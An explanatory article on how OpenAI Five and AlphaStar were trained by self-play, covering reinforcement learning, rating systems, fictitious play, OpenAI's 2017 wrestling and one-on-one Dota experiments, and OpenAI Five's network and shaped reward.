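# Competitive self-play in Dota 2 and StarCraft II: how the agents were trained, how well they played, and what carries over

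## The two games, and the idea of learning by playing against oneself

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against current or earlier copies of itself. In 2019, two programs trained largely this way reached the top level of video games that people play professionally. OpenAI Five, from the American AI company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions of Dota 2 that April (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). AlphaStar, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached the highest league of StarCraft II and a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

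### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 is played by two teams of five on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, called a hero. At the time of OpenAI's project, players chose from 117 heroes, each with its own abilities. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's ancient. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps continually walk from each base towards the other. Players collect gold from them and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger, so a team always has to choose between fighting now and collecting more gold first. A match lasts about 45 minutes. Dota 2 has full-time professional players, and the prize money at its 2019 world championship exceeded $35 million.

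StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a handful of workers who gather two resources, minerals and gas. The player can spend these on more workers, which increase income later, on buildings that unlock new technology, or on an army. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Games can last from a few minutes up to an hour. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro", and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the program, describes the balance between them as central to the game. Unlike a Dota 2 player, who controls one hero and has to cooperate with four teammates, a StarCraft player works alone and may command hundreds of units.

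Chess and Go were the standard tests of game-playing programs before Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The table compares the four games. The StarCraft II figures come from Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, and the other figures come from Berner and colleagues.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from a player | nothing | nothing | whatever the team's units and buildings cannot see | whatever the player's own units cannot see |
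| Timing | turns | turns | continuous | continuous |
| Decisions in one game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 | thousands |
| Options at each decision | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 per hero | about 10²⁶ |

The Dota 2 count of decisions is based on the game running at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acting on every fourth frame. The StarCraft figure for options is so large because each AlphaStar action specifies what to do, which units are to do it, where, and when the program will next act. The units can be any subset of those available, and twenty units have more than a million subsets. The number therefore depends on the interface. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, counted only about 10⁸ options when a program has to point and click roughly as a person does. Comparing 10²⁶ with 80,000 is a poor way to judge which of the two video games is harder,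 though both numbers are far larger than 250.

Hidden information and real-time play also rule out the search method that the strongest chess and Go programs relied on, which plays out possible continuations from the current position and compares where they lead. Dota 2 and StarCraft II do not pause while a program searches, and a program cannot play out continuations of a position it only partly sees. It has to send units to scout, remember what they saw, and guess the rest. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) add in *AI in Human-computer Gaming* that no part of a game with hidden information can be solved in isolation from the whole. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar do not use such search, and instead have a neural network that takes in the observations and directly outputs the next action.

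Another obstacle is the delay between a decision and its result. A StarCraft player who chooses the wrong building in the second minute may not find out until the armies meet. In 2017, standard methods still could not overcome these obstacles. The learning agents that Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained on the full game of StarCraft II made no significant progress, and amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs at the time.

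### Learning from reward

Both programs learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. At each step the program receives an observation and takes an action. Its policy is the function that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything the program has observed so far. In these systems the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Learning means adjusting these parameters, of which OpenAI Five has about 159 million.

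The reward is the score that comes back from the game. In its plainest form it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, with nothing before the end. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. One number after 20,000 steps is thin guidance. Designers can add a shaped reward, meaning extra reward for intermediate events such as gaining gold or killing an enemy hero, but such events only roughly track winning. The 2017 StarCraft software, for instance, offered the game's own running score as a reward, and a program can raise that score by mining peacefully.

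A second quantity, the value function, estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. With rewards only for winning and losing, it amounts to a forecast of the result. The policy-gradient method uses this forecast as a yardstick. After the program has taken action a in situation s, the training procedure computes the advantage A, which is the reward that actually followed minus the reward that the value function had predicted. It then changes the parameters θ by

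Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that would raise this probability, and α is a small step size. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely, and those that turned out worse become less likely.

Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the forecast is 0.5 when the policy sends a worker out to scout, which it does one time in ten. If the game ends in a win, A is +0.5 and scouting becomes somewhat more probable in similar situations. If the forecast had been 0.95, the same win would have changed that probability very little. A single game is poor evidence because the update favours every action in a won game, including blunders. Useful actions stand out from the rest only over a great many games. The expected result also depends on the opponent, so a good action is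 one that works against the players the program meets in training.

### Measuring skill

To follow progress over months, researchers need a scale. Most use ratings of the kind that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

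A player's expected score is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, about 76% with a 200-point lead, and about 91% with a 400-point lead. After a game, the system adjusts each rating in proportion to the difference between the player's actual and expected scores, so an upset changes the ratings a lot and a routine win barely changes them.

StarCraft II's online ladder uses the Match Making Rating (MMR) scale. OpenAI used TrueSkill, which is similar to Elo but also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. Points on these scales are not equivalent. On OpenAI's scale, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, a hand-written script that can defeat beginners has about 105, and the agent that beat the world champions has 254. With a gap of 8.3 points, the higher-rated player wins roughly 80% of games.

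All of these systems rate a player with a single number, which works as long as whoever beats a strong player also tends to beat weaker ones. This can fail, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, all three finish a tournament with the same rating. The ratings then predict an even contest for every pairing, but each pairing has a certain winner.

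### Why train against oneself

A program that learns a game by trial and error needs opponents. StarCraft II has built-in ones at ten levels of difficulty, but they follow handcrafted rules, and Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues call their strategies narrow and easy to exploit. A program trained against one of them learns to beat that set of rules. Human players cannot play enough games to train a program this way, and recordings of their games mainly teach it to imitate them.

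A learner that plays against copies of itself never runs out of opponents, and they are always about as strong as it is. At the start, both players act almost at random and each wins about half the time, so even a slightly better habit wins extra games. The opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the games informative. Nothing in this procedure limits the learner to the level of a human teacher.

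Self-play had already worked in board games. In the early 1990s, a backgammon program used it to learn to play at a high level. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2016, learned first from human games and then through self-play. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human games.

### Going round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows the weakness of this idea. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A learner that starts with rock and repeatedly learns the best response to its latest version will move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, so a rating based only on games between consecutive versions would rise forever, even though the fourth version is the same as the first.

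In a strategy cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so winning does not imply progress. Strategy games are prone to such cycles. As a rough illustration, an early attack may beat a player who has spent everything on workers, a rich economy may outgrow a careful defence, and a careful defence may stop the early attack. Each side commits its resources before it sees what the other has done, so no single choice is safe. DeepMind compared StarCraft with rock-paper-scissors in this respect. Yin and colleagues include Go among the games with cycles, and note that most games have both a part where strategies can be ranked and a part where they form cycles. Plain self-play still worked for Go, so the presence of cycles does not show how much harm they do in a particular game.

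Berner and colleagues describe a related failure, strategy collapse. An agent that plays only against its immediate predecessor needs only the narrow set of skills that beats that opponent, and it forgets how to play against others. For example, if all recent versions have stopped attacking early, the agent no longer practices defending against early attacks and may lose to the first human who tries one.

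In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players use this equal mixture, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as each player's strategy being a best response to those of the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees that the average result against any opponent is at least the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee against an opponent prepared specifically to beat it. Always playing rock loses one point a round to such an opponent, while the equal mixture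 loses nothing on average. But the equal mixture also wins nothing on average against a player who always chooses rock, so a strategy that is safe in this way can fail to exploit weak opponents.

### Answering the average

A learner could find the equal mixture without being told it by using fictitious play, a procedure George W. Brown proposed in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and again in a 1951 paper. The learner computes a best response to the average of everything played so far, instead of to the latest version only, as the other learner did.

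The sequence is easy to work out by hand for a player that starts with one rock and keeps its current move when another is equally good. It next plays paper three times, after which the record contains enough paper to make scissors the better reply. It then plays scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times. The next table shows the record at four moments, with the average gain per round of the best reply to it.

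| Moves so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 19 | 53% | 16% | 32% | 0.21 |
| 64 | 44% | 23% | 33% | 0.11 |
| 976 | 33% | 36% | 31% | 0.03 |

The frequencies approach one third each, and the exploitability of the average approaches zero. The latest move, however, keeps cycling from paper to scissors to rock, in ever longer stretches, and anyone who knew the current move could beat it every time. Fictitious play therefore produces a good average strategy but does not guarantee that the newest version is good. That matters for OpenAI Five because the agent that played the champions was the newest version, which Berner and colleagues mention as a difference between their method and fictitious play.

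Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure converges to the value of the game in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. At any point, the value lies between the least that one player's average play secures and the most that the other's concedes, and Robinson showed that these two bounds meet in the limit. The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If a strategy goes unused for a long stretch, play during that stretch is play in a smaller game, for which the result already holds. Brown had the two players update in turn, while modern textbooks have them update simultaneously, as Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (2007). Robinson's proof covers both versions.

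Fictitious play is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium outside zero-sum games. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, still with three moves per player, in which it never does. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) cover this history.

Even where convergence is certain, it can be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the remaining error always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Rock-paper-scissors behaves this way. In the table, the gain of the best reply falls by a factor of four as the number of moves grows about fifteenfold, from 64 to 976. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the general conjecture with a game of ten strategies a side, in which the error shrinks no faster than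 t^(−1/3) and the same tenfold reduction requires about a thousand times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) constructs games in which the exponent is as close to zero as one likes. If a game has a whole region of equilibria, the averages may also keep moving within it, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives conditions under which they must, however the players break ties. Robinson's theorem still holds, but it gives no useful estimate of how long training would take in a game like StarCraft II, where the number of strategies is vastly larger than ten.

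### From tables to neural networks

Brown's procedure treats each strategy as one line in a table, a complete plan for every situation that could arise. In a game with many turns, the number of such plans typically grows exponentially with the number of positions, so the table becomes too large to write down. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced both steps of the procedure with machine learning. Their agents play the game repeatedly and store what happens. They use reinforcement learning on the games against their opponents' average play to find an approximate best response, and supervised learning (training a model to reproduce given examples) on their own past behaviour to approximate their average strategy. The method came close to a Nash equilibrium in small poker games, which have hidden information.

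The theory leaves room for approximation, within limits. Heinrich and colleagues rely on a generalised form of fictitious play, in which the average strategy Π changes at step t by

Πₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ₊₁)Πₜ + αₜ₊₁(Bₜ + Mₜ₊₁).

Here Bₜ is a response to the opponent's average that falls short of the best response by at most εₜ, and Mₜ₊₁ is an error in recording the average. Convergence holds if the steps αₜ shrink to zero but add up to infinity, the recording errors cancel out over time, and the shortfall εₜ also goes to zero. The average changes only a little at each step, so a good response to the old average is still a fairly good response to the new one, and a modest amount of further learning may be enough. But a large neural network trained for a finite time on a finite sample of games is not guaranteed to bring the shortfall to zero, and in a game as big as Dota 2 nobody can compute the true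 best response to check.

Later researchers often use the name fictitious self-play more loosely, to mean training a best response to an even mixture of all earlier versions of an agent, without learning a separate average strategy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues use it this way, and they extended the method to train AlphaStar against an uneven mixture of opponents from a "league" of different agents. OpenAI Five played most of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. Nobody has proved that either procedure converges, but Robinson's theorem gives a reason to keep old opponents in training.

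## OpenAI's first self-play experiments in 2017: simulated wrestlers and one-on-one Dota

In 2017, two years before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI tried self-play on two smaller problems. In one, simulated bodies learned to wrestle and take penalty kicks. In the other, a program learned one-on-one Dota 2 and beat some of the best professionals. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor worked on both. In both experiments, an agent could do very well against the opponents it had trained with but fail against unfamiliar ones.

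### Four games for simulated bodies

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built four games in a physics simulator. Each agent had either a four-legged "ant" body with 8 motorised joints or a humanoid body with 17. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to opposite sides. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent runs and the other blocks. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout.

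The winner received +1,000 and the loser −1,000. In Sumo, both agents received −1,000 for a draw, so an agent gained nothing by holding out for one. The goalkeeper could earn an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still being on its feet at the end. The researchers included these rewards because they found that they made its defending look more realistic.

An agent that cannot yet stand almost never wins by chance, so the researchers began with a shaped reward for basic movement and phased this bonus out. The reward at step t was

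rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ) · 1[t = T] · R,

where sₜ is the movement bonus, R is the reward for the result, T is the last step of the game, and 1[t = T] equals 1 at that step and 0 before it. The weight αₜ falls steadily to zero. For the humanoid wrestler, the bonus rewarded standing upright near the centre of the ring and charged for effort and hard impacts. It typically lasted for 10–15% of training.

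The agents learned several behaviours that they were not directly rewarded for. Blockers raised a hand to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. One wrestler charged, and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly from side to side in front of the goalkeeper before shooting. To check that the bonus was not responsible for these behaviours, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept it throughout. These lost clearly to the agents whose bonus had ended. The wrestlers among them had learned to stand and move to the centre, which the bonus rewarded, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

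### Which past opponents to train against

When two agents trained only against each other's latest version, one of them often got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was steadier when each agent met randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. If v is the number of the latest version, the sampling rule is

opponent's version ~ Uniform(δv, v), with δ between 0 and 1.

If v = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, opponents come from versions 500 to 1,000. Setting δ = 1 leaves only the latest version, and δ = 0 gives every version an equal chance, which is the looser sense of fictitious self-play. Bansal and colleagues trained Sumo agents with four values of δ and had them play one another at many points in training. The table gives their average results, and the remaining games were draws.

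| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version alone produced the fewest wins for both bodies, but the best range of past versions differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and is a useless opponent, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still hard to beat. More history did not always help, since the humanoid that trained against the whole history lost about as often as the one that trained against the latest version. The exact ranking deserves little weight because the comparison used one agent per setting, and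 the researchers saw different random starts lead to different fighting styles.

Later work supports keeping old opponents more strongly than it supports any particular range of past versions. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to box. An agent trained against all past versions in equal proportion won 62% of its bouts against one trained only against the latest version, which cycled through strategies and forgot earlier skills. These boxers had learned human boxing movements before self-play began, which may be why even their early versions were worth training against. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a compromise for its own ant wrestlers and boxing humanoids. The latest version is the opponent in 60–80% of games, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

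Even with opponents sampled from past versions, Bansal and colleagues' agents overfitted to their particular opponents after very long training, and did poorly against agents that had started from a different random network. The researchers therefore trained three policies at once, each playing against current and earlier versions of all three. In Sumo, the best humanoid from such a group clearly beat the best of three trained separately. For ants, the two methods performed about equally well, perhaps because ants behaved much the same in every run.

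The surroundings caused a similar problem. Kickers that always found the ball in the same place learned to kick it only from there, but they did not learn to kick at all when the positions were fully randomised from the start. They did learn when the randomness started small and gradually increased.

### A wrestler in the wind

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the balance a humanoid learned from wrestling would help it withstand other forces. They put a trained wrestler alone in the ring, replaced the inputs describing its opponent with zeros, and pushed it with simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. After 50 calm steps, a gust struck every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its force at each step. For comparison, they also pushed a humanoid that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning, without an opponent. The table shows how many steps each lasted on average,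 over 200 trials of at most 500 steps.

| Initial force of each gust | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo agent | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
| Walking agent | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted longer at every force, and about twice as long in the lighter winds. Even in the lightest wind, though, it often fell before the 500 steps were up, and the walking agent lasted into the third gust on average. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the post that accompanied the paper, describes the difference more strongly, saying that the wrestler stayed upright while agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately".

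The test is good evidence that balance learned against an opponent can carry over to a different source of force without further training, but weak evidence that competition was the reason. The wrestler had practised standing while being shoved, whereas the walking agent had practised neither standing still nor resisting a shove. A humanoid trained alone to stand against random pushes would have been a fairer comparison. Wind and a wrestler's shove also disturb balance in similar ways, so the result is little evidence of transfer to less similar tasks, which researchers tested later.

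### One-on-one Dota

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program followed hand-written rules. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), an interview with Sidor and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Sidor recalls that a colleague spent about three months on the program and that a learning program beat it after a week or two of work.

The first learning experiment was a small exercise on a round island in which one hero had to kill another without being killed. People easily avoided the program by moving in ways that had not come up in its training. According to Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), the team then randomised the training games so that heroes sometimes moved faster or slower or briefly could not walk. After that, the program regularly beat people.

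OpenAI's next goal was one-on-one Dota, a format that some tournaments include. Each side has a single hero, and the first player to score two kills or destroy an enemy tower wins. In OpenAI's matches, both sides always played Shadow Fiend, a hero whose main attack, the raze, depends on precise timing and distance. The format removes teamwork and most of the long-term strategy of the full game. Irpan (2017) pointed out in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that it also makes self-play easier, since the network has to understand only one character and the same policy can play both sides.

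The program received information about heroes, creeps and terrain through the game's programming interface rather than from the screen, and it acted about as often as a person does. Its reward combined winning with simpler measures such as health and last hits (a player earns gold by landing the killing blow on a creep).

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot that learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating people. *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, qualifies this. The team listed a few dozen sets of items that the bot could buy, and chose one for its matches. They also separately trained the opening, in which a player walks in front of the friendly creeps to slow them down before the opponent appears. Brockman told Y Combinator that he had first trained a network to copy this manoeuvre from recordings of human games, and that a colleague then improved it by reinforcement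 learning. If the bot used that network on stage, it learned its opening partly by imitation.

The next table shows the bot's progress as OpenAI reported it. MMR is Dota 2's matchmaking rating. 58% of players were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent | MMR | Result for the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Tester | 1,500 | First success |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Won most games |
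| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | First win, narrowly |
| 7 August | Blitz, former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, professional | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C, professional | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, professional | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, top one-on-one player | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The bot played Dendi (Danil Ishutin) on the main stage of The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in Seattle. It won the first game in under ten minutes, and Dendi resigned the second soon after it began.

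The results in the table come from different versions of the bot, because it kept training and the team kept changing it. Sumail lost all six games to the 10 August version but won two of three against the 9 August version. Pajkatt won on 7 August by buying a magic wand early, an item that stores charges when a visible opponent uses abilities and lets its owner spend them to recover health in a fight. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. The team added the purchase to the list, and the bot learned about it by playing with and against it. They made the change during an existing training run because starting again would have taken about two weeks.

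Two days later, the newest version was taking damage in the first minutes for no apparent reason. OpenAI's semi-professional tester attacked to punish what looked like a mistake and lost. He needed several games to find a way to beat it. Self-play had produced a baiting strategy that drew other versions of the bot into attacking. With Arteezy due in three hours, the team combined two bots, using Monday's version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game. As the new version kept training, its opponents learned to counter the bait, and the baiting disappeared.

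### How visitors beat the bot

After the stage match, visitors to the tournament could play the bot. Valve, which makes Dota 2, offered 50 valuable in-game items to people who beat the bot. Dot Esports reported that non-professionals had won all 50 by the end of the day. Visitors played more than 1,000 games. The total number of wins is unknown, so 50 is best read as a minimum.

OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three groups. In the strangest, the player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps away just as they appeared and ran around the map with dozens of them in pursuit, while the player's own creeps wore down the undefended tower. Other visitors bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made them much faster than the bot at the start. This helped them get a quick first kill, and they needed only one more to win. Some strong players relied more on ordinary skill than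 on a trick, and won by landing three to five razes in quick succession at the start.

The bot beat Arteezy ten times but lost to the prize-winners, nearly all of whom he would presumably beat in a normal game. It had learned only from situations in its training games, and in self-play a strange strategy comes up only if some version of the bot tries it. Suppose that luring the creeps takes twenty unusual choices in a row, and that the bot makes each of them one time in ten. It would carry out the whole plan about once in 10²⁰ games. Learning would tend to make the early steps even rarer, because they would bring no visible benefit and might make the bot miss last hits. The wand was a simpler case, since the bot could not buy a set of items that was missing from its list.

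The professionals, by contrast, mostly played in the usual way, and the bot had practised many good versions of that style. They also played only a few games each, and Sidor thought they cared more about improving than about finding tricks. One professional who played hundreds of games later won 20–30% of the time, and Sidor said he did this by matching the bot at its own style. The visitors played more than 1,000 games between them, with a prize for winning by any means, so together they searched much more widely for weaknesses.

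Training against a larger pool of opponents prepares an agent for a strategy only if the pool contains that strategy or a similar one. Bansal and colleagues tested their wrestlers against other trained agents, so their experiments don't show what weaknesses people would have found. Rho and colleagues had four people play five games each against their ant wrestler. The people won two of the 20 games, but with so few games they had little chance to look for weaknesses.

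OpenAI concluded that its bot could still "be confused in situations very different from what it's seen". In the one-on-one game, OpenAI expected to fix each weakness as it had fixed the wand problem, by adding the missing situation to training. It did not expect this to work in the full five-a-side game, which Sidor called "one giant exploit", because teams there routinely win by doing what their opponents are not prepared for.

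## How OpenAI Five was trained

OpenAI trained its five-on-five system with the same basic method as its one-on-one bot, self-play with a shaped reward, but used far more computing power and more varied training games. The run that produced OpenAI Five lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Berner and colleagues describe the final system in detail. The team kept changing the system during those ten months, so some of the settings below are ranges.

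The agent started with random parameters. OpenAI (2018) reports that in an early version, the heroes at first walked aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training they were collecting gold and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies.

### What the agent observes and does

Like the one-on-one bot, OpenAI Five receives data from the game instead of reading the screen. At each step, it gets about 16,000 values. About 1,200 of these are categories, such as the name of an item, and the rest are quantities or yes-or-no facts. Most of the values describe individual units, and there is room for 189 units, including heroes, creeps and buildings. The values for each unit include its position, the direction it faces, its attack damage and its health at each of the last 16 steps. When an enemy hero disappears from view, the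 input repeats what was last visible.

The agent receives only information that a human player could get, but it gets everything at once, while a person has to click through menus and move the camera. Berner and colleagues don't think this biases the comparison with people much. They avoided using images as input partly because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

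An action has up to four parts. The agent picks a primary action (such as moving, attacking, casting a particular spell or using an item), a target unit, a point on a 9-by-9 grid around a unit, and a delay of zero to three frames. With at most 30 primary actions, this gives

30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080

combinations. Most of them are impossible or redundant at any given moment, because a spell may be recharging and an ordinary move needs no target unit. Hand-written filters remove primary actions that are unavailable. In the two games against the world champions, about eight primary actions were available at an average step, and the average number of complete actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero. The agent never learned to use the delay, and acting at once worked better.

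OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. The game keeps running while the network computes, so each action is based on the observation from one step earlier. As a result, the agent takes 167 to 267 milliseconds to react to a new event.

### One network for five heroes

The first layers of the network condense the 16,000 numbers into a single list. This list goes into a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The LSTM contains 84% of OpenAI Five's 159 million parameters, and its memory c consists of 4,096 numbers. At each step it uses the new input and its own previous output to compute proposed new contents g and three sets of "gates", f, i and o, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It then updates each number in the memory and produces an output h:

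cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new value to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory to use now. (The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.) Suppose one number in the memory records that an enemy hero has just walked into the forest. With a forget gate of 0.99, less than half of this value is left after ten seconds, or 75 steps, compared with 93% for a gate of 0.999. The network learns through training what to keep and for how long.

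The output h determines both the probabilities of the actions and the value function's forecast of future reward.

Five copies of this network control the five heroes. They have identical parameters, but each has its own memory and an extra input that identifies its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see, so the copies receive nearly the same information, apart from details such as each unit's distance from their own hero. The copies cannot send one another messages, but just before the LSTM, the system takes the largest value at each position across the first quarter of the five lists and passes the result to all five copies. This gives each copy some information about the others' inputs.

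### What remained scripted

Hand-written rules made several decisions for the agent:

- the order in which a hero improves its abilities
- which items it buys
- which of its items it keeps ready for use and which it holds in reserve
- how the courier, a unit that delivers items from the shop, moves around

The team began by giving the network control over a few actions and added more over time. Each addition took engineering work, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid a new action entirely before it had come across the rare situations in which the action helped. Once the agent was beating the best human players, the team saw no reason to replace the scripts that still controlled the remaining actions.

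Training games used random teams, so the network did not learn to choose heroes. For matches against people, a separate program chose them by comparing the network's predicted results for different line-ups. The agent could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once.

OpenAI's 2018 statement that the system used no human data is nearly true of the final version, in that the network never trained on recordings of human games. Its designers still gave it a lot of human knowledge through the scripts, and even more through the reward.

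### The reward

The team used its knowledge of the game to write the shaped reward at the start of the project, and made only small changes afterwards. The table shows some of the entries. A team reward goes to each of the five heroes, and an individual reward goes only to the hero concerned.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Team |
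| Destroying one of the outermost towers | 2.25 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | Individual |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | Individual |
| Dying | −1 | Individual |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Individual |
| Landing a last hit on a creep | −0.16 | Individual |

The rewards for kills and last hits are negative because the agent is already rewarded heavily for the gold and experience they bring. With this correction, a last hit is worth about 0.4 in total.

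The reward for health depends on how much a hero has left. If x is the fraction of full health, its worth is

2 · (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2.

A hero's drop from full health to 90% reduces the reward by 0.10, while a drop from 20% to 10% reduces it by 0.35. The agent therefore has a stronger incentive to protect a hero that is close to death.

Berner and colleagues then adjusted these rewards for the time in the game. Heroes become much stronger as a match goes on, and one who struggled to kill a single creep in the first minutes may later kill many with one spell. Without a correction, most of the reward would come late and the agent would learn little about the opening. The system therefore multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

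0.6^(t/10),

where t is the time in minutes. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.22 after thirty and 0.10 after forty-five. A barracks would be worth more than victory at the very start of a game, but after thirty minutes it is worth only 1.3, and a win is still worth 5.

The system also subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero on both teams collects 600 gold, each has a reward of 3.6 before the subtraction and zero after it. OpenAI did this to keep the agents from finding situations in which both sides gain. Otherwise, two copies of the same policy might learn to share the map and avoid fighting.

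The last adjustment deals with teamwork. If a hero receives only its own rewards, it has little reason to make a sacrifice for a teammate. If all five share everything equally, each receives rewards for things it had nothing to do with, which makes it harder to learn which actions helped. OpenAI set the balance with a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit, τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄.

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earns itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and rᵢ is the reward that hero finally receives. If one hero earns 2 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.4.

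| Team spirit | Reward for the hero who earned it | Reward for each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

OpenAI Five's "team spirit" setting was the fraction of each hero's reward that was shared equally across the team. Sharing did not change the team's total reward. Team spirit was 0.3 at the start of training and 1.0 at the end. When short, small-scale runs compared fixed values, 0 gave the fastest progress at the very beginning and 0.5 was best somewhat later. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best for a skilled agent, because the team wins or loses together, but they did not test this separately.

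### What a shaped reward can get wrong

Berner and colleagues loosely based their reward on potential-based shaping, which assigns a score to every situation and rewards the agent for changes in that score. An agent that returns to an earlier situation gains nothing overall, because its score is the same as before. A proof shows that such extra rewards do not change which policy is best. OpenAI's reward does not always follow this method. For example, a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for having gained it. The proof therefore does not apply, and the agent could in principle learn to collect rewards in ways that do not help it win.

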